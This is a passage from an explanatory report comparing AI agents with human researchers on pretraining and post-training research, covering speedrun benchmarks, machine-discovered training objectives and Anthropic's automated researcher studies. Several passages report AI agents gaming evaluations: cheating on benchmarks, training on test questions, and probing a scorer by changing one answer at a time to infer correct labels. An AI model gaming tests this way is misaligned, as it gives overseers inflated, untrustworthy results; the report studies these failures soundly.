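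The agents' gain was also expensive. Prime Intellect used otherwise idle processors, but at $3 an hour its 14,000 H200 hours would have cost $42,000. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, or about $5,000 for 2%. The two sums aren't fully comparable, because METR's figure excludes the computing that people use and training steps aren't the same as time. But they suggest that the agents used a great deal of compute for a gain that a modest amount of skilled labour might have achieved.

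METR proposes a more careful way to compare agents with people. It estimates how much improvement each would achieve for a given total cost, including the agent's model, the experiments and human labour. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, and agents are the better value only below it. In preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000, METR estimated the horizon at between $0 and $3,000. A horizon of $0 would mean that people are the better choice at any budget, and even $3,000 is not much more than the labour cost of a single 1% improvement.

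### Other tests of training code

In early tests, agents only had to repeat what people had already done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent gets the code for one record and has to match the next. If the next record cut the time from 5 minutes to 4, an agent that reached 4.5 would recover half of the speed-up. In some versions the agent also gets hints, which range from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) to a description like one in a research paper. The reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled even with detailed hints. Since those hints supplied the ideas, a lack of good ideas can't explain the failures.

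Newer agents can beat human records, but on average they still fall far short. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a May 2026 test from Intology, the company behind Locus, found that coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress on the same problems. The agents spent most of their compute tuning hyperparameters. Some considered changes to the algorithm more often, but they usually avoided trying them. Agents also tend to stick with their first approach in post-training, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to pretraining.

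One of the agents in Intology's test was autoresearch, which Karpathy released in 2026. It is a program of about 630 lines, according to AI Productivity, and lets an agent run training experiments overnight on a single graphics processor. METR mentions that autoresearch has found speed-ups for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models. The nanochat *Leaderboard* ranks entries by how quickly they beat GPT-2's average test score. This complements the NanoGPT contest, because a change has to improve what the model can do and not just its loss.

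Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups on a task of its own. It gives Claude a program that trains a small language model on CPUs and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible. Claude made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Claude's result doesn't show that it outdid the contestants who took nearly two years to achieve a 31-fold speed-up, because the size of a speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Claude was free to make all the easy improvements at once. The task measures how well a model can engineer training code, which is useful in both pretraining and post-training. It provides little evidence about whether the model could find a better architecture or choose better data for a large run.

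### OpenAI's two tests

OpenAI comes closest to a direct comparison in its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, which gives four models' scores on one test of pretraining research and one of post-training research.

| Model | NanoGPT (pretraining) | PostTrainBench Lite (post-training) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.65% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.69% | 50.3% |

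It is tempting to read the table as showing that Sol is five times as good at post-training research as at pretraining research, but the two percentages measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines both. In the NanoGPT test, an agent has one H100 and must make a small model reach a target score as quickly as possible. Its own score is the share of the training time that it saves:

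(baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

If the original code takes 100 minutes and the agent's version takes 90.31, the agent scores 9.69%. To score 100%, it would have to train the model in zero time. The best human solution scores 72.38%.

PostTrainBench Lite is a shortened version of the public PostTrainBench. It uses three of the four base models and four of the seven benchmarks, for twelve combinations, and gives the agent five hours instead of ten on one H100. The score is the percentage of the gap between the base model and the developer's assistant version that the agent closes. OpenAI scores results below the base model as 0% and results at or above the assistant version as 100%. A session also scores 0% if an AI judge finds cheating.

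The pretraining scores are easier to interpret as a share of the best human result. Sol's 9.69% is 13% of the 72.38% that people have achieved, while GPT-5.5 gets 4% and Terra 20%. Sol's 13% is not far from the 9.3% in Intology's test. With this rescaling, 0% means no progress and 100% means matching a human result on both of OpenAI's tests, and Sol scores 13% in pretraining and 50% in post-training.

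The human result was harder to match in pretraining than in post-training, though. Dozens of people had competed for the fastest pretraining time, and their best solution was built for that one task. The assistant versions used for comparison in post-training are general-purpose models, so specialists who cared only about function calling, for instance, could probably beat them at it.

The starting points also differ. In post-training, an agent can make quick progress by teaching a base model the answer format. The NanoGPT baseline was probably much harder to improve. The system card links to the contest's record of 19 November 2024, which took about five minutes in the original contest. A time 72.38% shorter would be about 1.4 minutes, close to the record that METR gives for March 2026. If the November 2024 record was the baseline, people had already made the program about nine times as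 fast before the agents began. But many of the later improvements were public, so the models may have seen them in training and still recovered only a small part of the gain.

### Which score grew faster

If we compare changes over time instead of levels, the result depends on how we measure the change. The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure of progress | Pretraining | Post-training |
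|---|---|---|
| Sol's score divided by GPT-5.5's | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Percentage points gained | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Share of the remaining distance to the human result that Sol covered | 10% | 19% |

The pretraining score grew much faster than the post-training score in proportion to where each started. This is partly because GPT-5.5 had barely improved the pretraining baseline, so even a small further gain was a large relative increase. On the other two measures, post-training improved more. We can't tell from any of the three whether agents will take over pretraining or post-training research first, because nobody knows how much harder progress is near the end of either scale than at the beginning.

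The smaller model Terra scored higher than Sol on both tests, even though it costs half as much per token and OpenAI describes Sol as its flagship. Terra's 1.2-point lead in post-training could easily be chance, given how much scores varied between Rank and colleagues' repeated runs. In pretraining, Terra led by 4.8 points, which made its score about 50% higher than Sol's. If chance can produce a difference that large, it could also account for much of the 7-point gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

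There are other possible explanations. OpenAI observed that models given more time to reason sometimes did worse because they fitted their work too narrowly to the post-training test. Cheating may also have lowered Sol's score, since a session with cheating counts as zero. METR found an unusually high rate of cheating by Sol in its own software tests, though OpenAI doesn't give a rate for PostTrainBench Lite.

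OpenAI thinks that Sol and Terra have become much better at tuning a small pretraining run, but that this doesn't show they can plan and operate a very large one. In the post-training test, it found that the models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't yet reliably carry out a full recipe across different base models and goals.

Later releases have added little to the comparison. OpenAI didn't repeat the tests for the August updates to GPT-5.6, because the updated Sol had similar abilities to the July version. It ran both tests on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT and repeats the warning about the small scale, but draws no conclusion from the post-training results. For the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September, the system card covers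 only debugging and writing low-level programs.

### What a fair comparison would need

Agents should have the same total budget in both fields, including the cost of running their own models, not just equal time on the same processor. If OpenAI's NanoGPT baseline is the five-minute record, one run takes about 40 minutes on a single H100, so an agent could do seven runs in five hours. In post-training, it might use the same five hours for one long run or dozens of short ones. Agents shouldn't be held to the same number of experiments in both fields, because that would remove the benefit of cheaper experiments, which are the main reason to expect post-training research to speed up first.

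Experienced researchers would also have to do the same tasks with the same budgets. METR's expenditure horizon would then give a common unit for the two fields. If agents were the better value for post-training budgets up to $30,000, but for pretraining budgets only up to $3,000, post-training would be clearly ahead, even though pretraining results are measured in training time and post-training results in test scores. METR has estimated only the pretraining side so far. A post-training estimate would require paying specialists to improve the same small models for the same narrow goals, instead of using general-purpose assistants as the human standard. Both tests should use problems whose solutions aren't yet public, such as the latest contest record and a newly released base model with new test questions.

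The comparison should also count only gains that remain on larger models. Researchers could measure these by training larger models with and without the changes that agents and people found on small ones. Muon would pass this test in pretraining. Post-training recipes should be tested the same way, because Khatri and colleagues found that a component that seemed unnecessary on an 8-billion-parameter model helped on a larger one. An agent with a clear lead on small post-training tasks might lose much of it on larger models if its recipes depended more on the particular base model than its pretraining improvements did.

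## Training objectives discovered by machines

The agents on PostTrainBench and in the NanoGPT contest mostly recombined methods people had already published. Machines have a better record of invention in one small part of post-training, the objective, which is the formula that training minimizes or maximizes. It usually takes only a few lines of code. DPO and several other well-known methods consist of little more than an objective, so a new objective can amount to a new method that other researchers can try on their own models. Automated searches have produced objectives that perform about as well as the best human-designed ones, or slightly better. No leading company is publicly known to have used one in its models, though companies rarely publish such details.

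### What an objective does

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training increases the reward that a model earns for its answers, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, explain how DPO follows from this. The ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(reward/β). An answer's reward therefore equals β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. This term cancels when two answers are compared, and the difference between their rewards is βρ, where

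ρ = log(new / old probability of the better answer) − log(new / old probability of the worse answer)

DPO assumes that the chance of a person preferring the better answer rises with βρ along an S-shaped curve. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then means minimizing

log(1 + e^(−βρ))

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the answer that gets 8 euros for the pencils and halved the probability of the one that gets 24. Then ρ is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. With β = 0.05, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.659.

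Many other losses of the form f(βρ) would also teach a model to favour the better answer, and each choice of f gives a different method. The DPO loss keeps falling as ρ rises, but more and more slowly. A method called SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βρ), which stops falling once βρ reaches 1. Another, IPO, uses (βρ − 1)², which rises again if βρ goes above 1.

Reasoning models usually learn from rewards instead of pairs. The standard method for this, and the baseline in most research on the subject, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer to a question against the rest of its group. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets an advantage:

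Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers to the pencil question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

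GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. It takes this limit from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Let u be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training then maximizes the average of

min(u·A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps u between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no further credit for making a good token more than 20% more probable.

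### Rules learned from simulated robots and games

One way to search for an objective is to represent it as a neural network and adjust the network until it trains good models. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) at Google DeepMind tried this to see whether a program could find alternatives to even the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. The rule they found could solve simple tasks, but general rules of this sort tended to do worse than human-designed algorithms.

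Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, had more success by searching only for a replacement for PPO's clipping. Their network takes u and A and returns a penalty for changing the model's behaviour. An existing theory guarantees that an algorithm of this type improves steadily, at least in idealized conditions, if the penalty is never negative and has zero value and zero slope when the behaviour hasn't changed. They built the network so that every version of it met these requirements.

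The search had two loops. The inner loop used one version of the rule to train a controller for a simulated four-legged robot from start to finish. The outer loop scored each version by the trained controller's average reward. It made small random changes to the rule's network, trained a new controller with each version, and moved the network towards the versions that scored better.

The search tested 32 versions in each of 672 rounds, which required about 21,500 complete training runs. It took two days on four V100s, an older Nvidia processor, or about half a minute per run on one processor. The same number of runs would cost about half a million dollars at $24 each, the average price of a job in Zhou and colleagues' campaign, and more than $200 million at the price of Khatri and colleagues' smallest comparisons. Even post-training runs are therefore too expensive for this kind of search,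 unless researchers find a way to use far fewer of them.

The learned rule beat PPO on most of the simulated robots, although the search had used only one of them and the hyperparameters were ones that people had chosen for PPO. Lu, Kuba and colleagues then studied the network and condensed its main features into a two-line formula, which did equally well. They named it Discovered Policy Optimisation. (It shares the abbreviation DPO with direct preference optimization, but the two are unrelated.) The penalty is

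- max(0, (u − 1)A − 2 tanh((u − 1)A / 2)) if A is zero or positive
- max(0, log(u)A − 0.6 tanh(log(u)A / 0.6)) if A is negative

PPO abruptly stops encouraging a good action when u reaches 1 + ε, whereas the discovered formula reduces the encouragement gradually. For an action with an advantage of 1, the encouragement is still at 79% of its original strength when the action has become twice as probable, and at 42% when it has become three times as probable. If a bad action, with an advantage of −1, has become half as probable, the formula pushes its probability back up a little, so the robot keeps trying it occasionally.

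People contributed a lot to this discovery. They supplied the theory and the final formula, and they started the search close to PPO. When Lu, Kuba and colleagues started from scratch, they used 350 of Google's TPU processors for two days and got a much weaker rule. It reproduced part of PPO's clipping, but only for actions with negative advantages. They also warn that the better rule may be fitted to details of the PPO program they built on.

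DeepMind's DiscoRL shows that a search for a training objective can succeed without starting from a human algorithm. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the work, which appeared in *Nature*. A network that starts out random defines the whole loss and determines what the agents learn to predict. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the search gradually finds useful things for them to represent. Some ended up predicting events that bring large rewards.

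In the inner loop, many agents learn with the shared network, each in its own environment. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the network would affect the agents' performance, then adjusts the network to improve their performance. This gives more information per run than trying random changes, but it takes a lot of computing because the calculation has to trace the effect through the agents' learning. DeepMind built a system that could handle hundreds of agents in parallel.

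DeepMind found the first rule, Disco57, by searching on 57 Atari games. It tested the rule without further adjustment on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103. It also tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search had included. DiscoRL outperformed the best existing algorithms on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. More varied environments produced better rules, and the rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in the search.

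This is the best evidence so far that a machine can invent a general learning method. However, its environments were games, where an agent can start from nothing and collect experience with little compute. A language model starts with everything it learned in pretraining and may write thousands of tokens before it gets a reward, so a rule that works well for games may not suit it. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes searching for a loss on simulated robots, which takes little compute, and then using that loss on a language model.

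### Losses proposed by a language model

A language model already knows much of the published research, so it can propose plausible objectives instead of random changes. Lu, Chan and colleagues used GPT-4 to search for a better f(βρ) in four steps:

1. They showed GPT-4 the code for several established losses, together with their scores.
2. GPT-4 proposed a new loss and wrote the code for it. A program checked that the code worked, and if it didn't, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
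3. The program trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss. The starting checkpoint, the preference pairs and the hyperparameters stayed the same each time.
4. The trained model answered the questions in MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation that GPT-4 grades out of 10. GPT-4 received the score and proposed another loss.

They tested about 100 losses, compared with the 21,500 runs in the robot search. In a smaller trial with image classifiers, GPT-4 first refined a standard loss, then tried a different one, and then combined the two for a further gain. This looks more like a researcher's work than random search. Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that researchers had done very little to compare such approaches, so it's hard to say which way of searching is better overall.

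Lu, Chan and colleagues picked out one of the losses and called it DiscoPOP, for Discovered Preference Optimization. It blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

(1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s · e^(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/0.05))

The weight s depends on how well the model already separates the two answers. It is ½ when ρ is zero and approaches 1 as ρ grows. With β = 0.05, as in the search, and ρ = 2, βρ is 0.1. This gives s = 0.881, a DPO loss of 0.644 and an exponential loss of 0.905. The blend is 0.119 × 0.644 + 0.881 × 0.905, or about 0.874. The table shows this and other values.

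| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −2 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.874 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

Training moves a model in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the table, the DPO loss always falls as ρ increases, so training with it always pushes the model towards the better answer. The DiscoPOP loss rises between ρ = −2 and ρ = 2. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, within that range, so the first update pushes the model towards the worse answers.

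A human designer would probably have rejected this formula because it isn't convex. Researchers usually choose convex losses, whose curves have no humps, so that training can't get stuck in a valley on the wrong side of a hump. DiscoPOP has a valley at about ρ = −2.4 and a hump at about ρ = 1.4. Lu, Chan and colleagues noticed the non-convex stretch and the odd slope at the start. They suggest that these may help by adding randomness or by changing what the model learns first, but they didn't test either explanation.

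The shape may also explain why DiscoPOP is sensitive to β. In a test where a small model had to write positive film reviews, training failed to converge when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. The hump is then at about ρ = 7 instead of 1.4, so the model has to go much further in the right direction before the loss starts to help. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. The search had used only β = 0.05, so a loss that failed at other values could still get a high score.

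### DiscoPOP's lead over DPO

The next table compares DiscoPOP with DPO and with two other losses from the search. The second row shows a model that Hugging Face trained with the same DPO loss. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, and its adjusted version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The last column gives the percentage of summaries that the judge preferred to the ones humans chose.

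| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | not tested |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |

On MT-Bench, DiscoPOP leads DPO by 0.028 points, less than the 0.078-point gap between the two models trained with DPO. Its lead of about two points on AlpacaEval 2 is only 1.4 standard errors, and after the adjustment for length, DiscoPOP is practically level with Hugging Face's DPO model. It also did slightly worse than DPO at summarizing. On the film reviews, it got more reward than DPO at low values of β, except where β was so low that training failed.

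DBAQL had the highest score in the search but did worse than DPO on both other tests, which suggests that the search partly selected for luck or for fit to one benchmark. Lu, Chan and colleagues guarded against this by testing the losses on new tasks, but they also used those tasks to decide which loss to present as DiscoPOP, so a fresh test would probably show a smaller lead for DiscoPOP.

PADLL did at least as well as DiscoPOP on every measure in the table, and its formula is much simpler. It is the DPO loss with half as much weight on pairs where ρ is below zero, and slightly less weight overall. A person could easily have tried this small change. The search may have been useful more because GPT-4 could test about 100 such ideas than because its ideas were original.

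### Searches for reasoning models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar searches to the reinforcement learning of reasoning models. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They gave language models a program that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO, and asked for ideas that would raise Qwen's accuracy within a fixed training time. The language models could change anything except the evaluation. In each round they proposed 50 ideas, another program turned the ideas into code and ran them in parallel, and the language models saw the results before the next round. Some new ideas combined earlier successes, while others had to differ from anything already tried.

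GRPO reached 48.0%, and the best idea, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 69.4%, a gain far too large to be noise. The idea kept the group's average reward as the point of comparison but removed the clipping and the ratio u, which leaves one of the oldest methods in reinforcement learning. Sonnet found it early and reached its best score after careful hyperparameter tuning. Lu, Chan and colleagues had already mentioned several human efforts from 2024 to simplify reinforcement learning for language models in this way.

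The baseline was also weak. Students in a Stanford course had worked on the same problem with the same time limit, and the best of them reached 68.8%. That student had achieved almost the whole gain, and the search scored 0.6 points higher. Matching the best student within three rounds is still impressive and would be useful to any team with an untuned recipe.

It isn't clear that the result would hold in a longer run. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, and in Khatri and colleagues' study some recipes became unstable only after thousands of GPU-hours. A search that uses short runs can't detect this kind of failure, so it will tend to remove safeguards that seem to have no effect.

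Si and colleagues used the same system on pretraining, which makes their study a rare comparison of the two fields. On a version of the NanoGPT contest, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record at the time was 2.1 minutes. The models therefore fell far short of the human result in pretraining, although they matched it in post-training. However, as in OpenAI's tests, the human standard was much tougher in pretraining, since the post-training competitors were students.

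Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds of search, while Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to have better ideas, using the results of the experiments as its reward. The average idea improved but the best one didn't, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to carry out. Research depends more on the best idea than on the average one, so rewarding agents for successful experiments may not be enough to make them better researchers.

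*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searched for more substantial changes to GRPO. The system looks up relevant lessons from published papers and earlier attempts, then writes and runs a new program. A separate component analyses the logs and records the lessons. Over 300 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, the system found ten algorithms that beat GRPO, but only three of them kept their advantage on a 14-billion-parameter model. This is one of the few tests of whether a machine-discovered objective works on a larger model.

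The best algorithms beat GRPO by up to 12.5 points on AMC32 and 11.67 points on AIME24, both based on American mathematics competitions, and by 5.04 points on OlympiadBench. AIME24 has 30 questions, so 11.67 points is only three and a half more correct answers. OlympiadBench has many more questions and is probably a better guide to the real gain. Xu and colleagues say that testing one candidate in their main tasks takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours. At 50 GPU-hours each, 300 candidates would take 15,000 GPU-hours, or about $45,000 at the H100 price. A company could easily justify spending this on a lasting gain of five points, but not on one that disappeared with the next base model.

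Other researchers keep the training algorithm and search for a better reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which a program generates candidate reward functions, checks that they work, and trains a model with each one using GRPO. The program then ranks the functions by how well the resulting models reason and uses the ranking to generate new candidates. A reward function might, for example, give credit for the correct answer and partial credit for clear working. The ranking has to come from a separate test, because otherwise a function could rank highly just by giving generous rewards.

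People are improving on GRPO too. *LAD* (2026) presents an objective that trains a model to spread its probability over all the good answers, in proportion to their advantages, instead of concentrating on the best. It reports consistent gains over GRPO on six mathematics tests and three programming tests, with the same training compute. To show that a machine has done better than people, its objective should therefore be compared with the best human-designed one, not just with GRPO, after equally careful tuning of both.

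### Whether the objective matters most

Even a clearly better objective might not add much to a finished recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that a different loss function hardly changed the ceiling of their full recipe. Preference optimization raised Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score by 21 points, while replacing DPO with DiscoPOP raised another model's score by about two points. The two models and their data differ, but the comparison suggests that good preference data matters much more than the exact objective.

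Agents also seem to have gained more by improving data. One of Zhou and colleagues' agents gained 7.6 points by changing its training data, not its objective. Xu and colleagues also applied their system to pretraining, where better data cleaning raised average scores by 3.96 points and the best new architecture raised them by 0.97. These comparisons are indirect. A proper test would give the same agents the same budget to improve either the objective or the data and environments, and then train larger models with the results.

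One advantage of a new objective over better data is that other developers can adopt it by changing a few lines of code. DeepMind has publicly released Disco103, and the code for DiscoPOP is also public. Adoption by a leading developer would be much stronger evidence that an objective works than another gain over GRPO, because the developer would have tested it at full scale against its own best recipe.

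In all of these searches, people also made the decision to change the objective. They supplied the baseline, the data and the score, and the machine found the formula. *TrainExplorer* describes how agents that have to choose what to change rarely go beyond supervised fine-tuning.

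## Whether agents can choose what to try

If agents need people to decide what is worth trying, researchers' judgement will limit the pace of post-training research however many agents a company runs. Studies from 2026 suggest that whether agents need this help depends on the task. Agents can do well without much judgement when they can make many cheap attempts and a score shows which one worked best. They do badly on questions without a score, and an agent working alone often keeps to its first approach even after its scores stop rising.

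### How rarely agents change strategy

Lim and colleagues applied their distinction between executing a strategy and revising it to the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench sessions. Only a new algorithm, data source or sequence of stages counts as a change of strategy. The distinction lets them divide the gap between an agent's result and the best possible result into two parts:

V* − V = (V* − V*(s)) + (V*(s) − V)

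V is the agent's best score, V*(s) is the best score anyone could reach with the agent's strategy s, and V* is the best score with any strategy. Suppose an agent reaches 60% with SFT, while perfectly executed SFT would reach 65% and the best strategy, reinforcement learning, could reach 80%. Of the 20-point gap, 15 points are due to the strategy and 5 to execution, so the agent can't gain more than 5 points by tuning its SFT.

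The agents started at least one training run in 900 of the sessions. Lim and colleagues compared each run with the next one in the same session and found a change of strategy in only 74 of the 3,557 pairs (2.1%). The data source changed 38 times, the algorithm 35 times and the sequence of stages once. Even if each change happened in a different session, more than 90% of these sessions had none. The true rate is probably a little higher, because the records often omitted the data source. Among the 1,401 pairs where it was recorded, the source changed 2.7% of the time.

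The first strategy tried depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with SFT of the whole model, while OpenAI's Codex usually began with a form of SFT that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. This difference appeared with every combination of benchmark and base model.

Keeping the same strategy can be the right choice. In one session, an agent switched from SFT to DPO and its model's score on a writing test fell from 0.539 to 0.478. In another, the same switch roughly doubled the score, from about 8% to 16.7%. The low rate of switching strategies therefore doesn't prove that the agents chose badly, so Lim and colleagues also ran their own experiments.

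### What advice and instructions changed

In separate sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 trained Qwen3-1.7B for school mathematics, writing Python functions and competition mathematics. Working alone, it closed 48.6% of the gap between the base model and the developer's assistant version. Lim and colleagues then gave it a journal for results and lessons, a library of advice on training, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. With these aids it closed 75.1% of the gap, so better execution alone could improve results a lot.

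The aids did not lead the agent to change its strategy. Lim and colleagues counted the second agent's suggestions in one session for each benchmark. The main agent followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In the Python session, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports. The main agent wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it, and trained 14 versions with SFT instead. The 21 strategy suggestions include repeated advice, so they are evidence about only a few decisions.

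A direct instruction worked better. For each benchmark, Lim and colleagues resumed one finished session from a point partway through, with a new instruction and the same time remaining.

| What happened from that point | School mathematics | Python functions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent continued as it had originally | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| The agent was free to choose but had to reconsider its strategy | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
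| The agent had to switch to a named strategy | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Each named strategy included reinforcement learning with an automatic check. When the instruction was only to reconsider, the agent kept to SFT every time.

The gain of 17.44 points in school mathematics is less impressive next to the agent's other results. Opus 4.6 averaged 64.7% on this test without aids and 77.3% with them. The session that Lim and colleagues redirected had the aids but was on course for 47.76%, so the instruction raised a poor run to about the agent's usual level without aids. Lim and colleagues also chose the moment and the new strategy after seeing how the session ended. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can stay with a failing plan even when someone asks it to reconsider, but weaker evidence that switching to reinforcement learning usually adds 17 points.

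An instruction before training had a different effect. In competition mathematics, a human reviewer asked the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The agent did so competently, and skipped the short SFT stage in its revised plan after finding that the base model could already produce the right answer format. But it kept to reinforcement learning as firmly as it had to SFT in other sessions, although most of its later runs scored zero.

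Agents can evidently carry out strategies that they wouldn't have chosen, so a team could give each of several agents a different strategy and keep the best model. There are only a few strategies to try on a small model, so this needs little expertise, but it multiplies the cost.

Newer models may also be better at changing their approach. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because the newer Claude models they tried gave very uneven results or trained on test questions.

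### Two teams of agents at Anthropic

Anthropic researchers have reported better results from teams of agents that share their findings. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to find a way of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The task stands in for a future problem in AI safety, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, labelled the training examples and got many of them wrong. The student, with 4 billion, had to learn from these labels without simply copying the mistakes. The agents tried to raise the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

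(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% with a new method and 80% with correct labels, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

The second study is closer to ordinary post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents post-train small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or making claims that a source doesn't support. The agents began with a survey of published methods. Each then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, received a score and tried again. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. A method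 that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance to a perfect score on three benchmarks would get 40%, and one that failed to improve any one of them would get zero.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 for each behaviour, using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total | Up to 48 hours for each behaviour |
| Cost | About $18,000, including computing | About $4 per agent-hour, excluding processors |
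| Human comparison | Two researchers tuned four known methods for 7 days | 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas, with up to 8 hours for each |
| Result | Agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, people 0.23 | Agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people proposed one |
| New data | The best method also worked in mathematics and programming, another only in mathematics | The top method beat the original model on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours |
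| Larger models | No clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Gains remained on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large |

Both comparisons with humans favour the agents. The two researchers in the first study tuned published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained with many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed their answer to one test question at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tactics, which may have inflated the score of 0.97. The tests in mathematics and programming are therefore better evidence that the best method works.

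In the second study, the human researchers each wrote down an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. However, the agents took only 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. At $4 an hour each, five agents would have cost about $130 by then, not counting processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid.

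It is less clear how useful the agents' methods would be in a commercial model. On Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better methods from the first study gained half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't adapt it well enough, but also observe that their agents tended to exploit features of particular data and models.

The methods in the second study carried over better, but they lowered the models' scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged other abilities, but their check used so few test questions that it could miss a drop of around 11 points. Lambert considers improving a model without making it worse at other things the hardest part of post-training, and these agents only had to avoid obvious damage.

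Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to an AI company's own work. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's training against bad behaviour. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, the checkpoint scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It also chose its solution using the same kind of test that produced the 65%, whereas the released model had to meet many other requirements.

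### Whether the teams needed human direction

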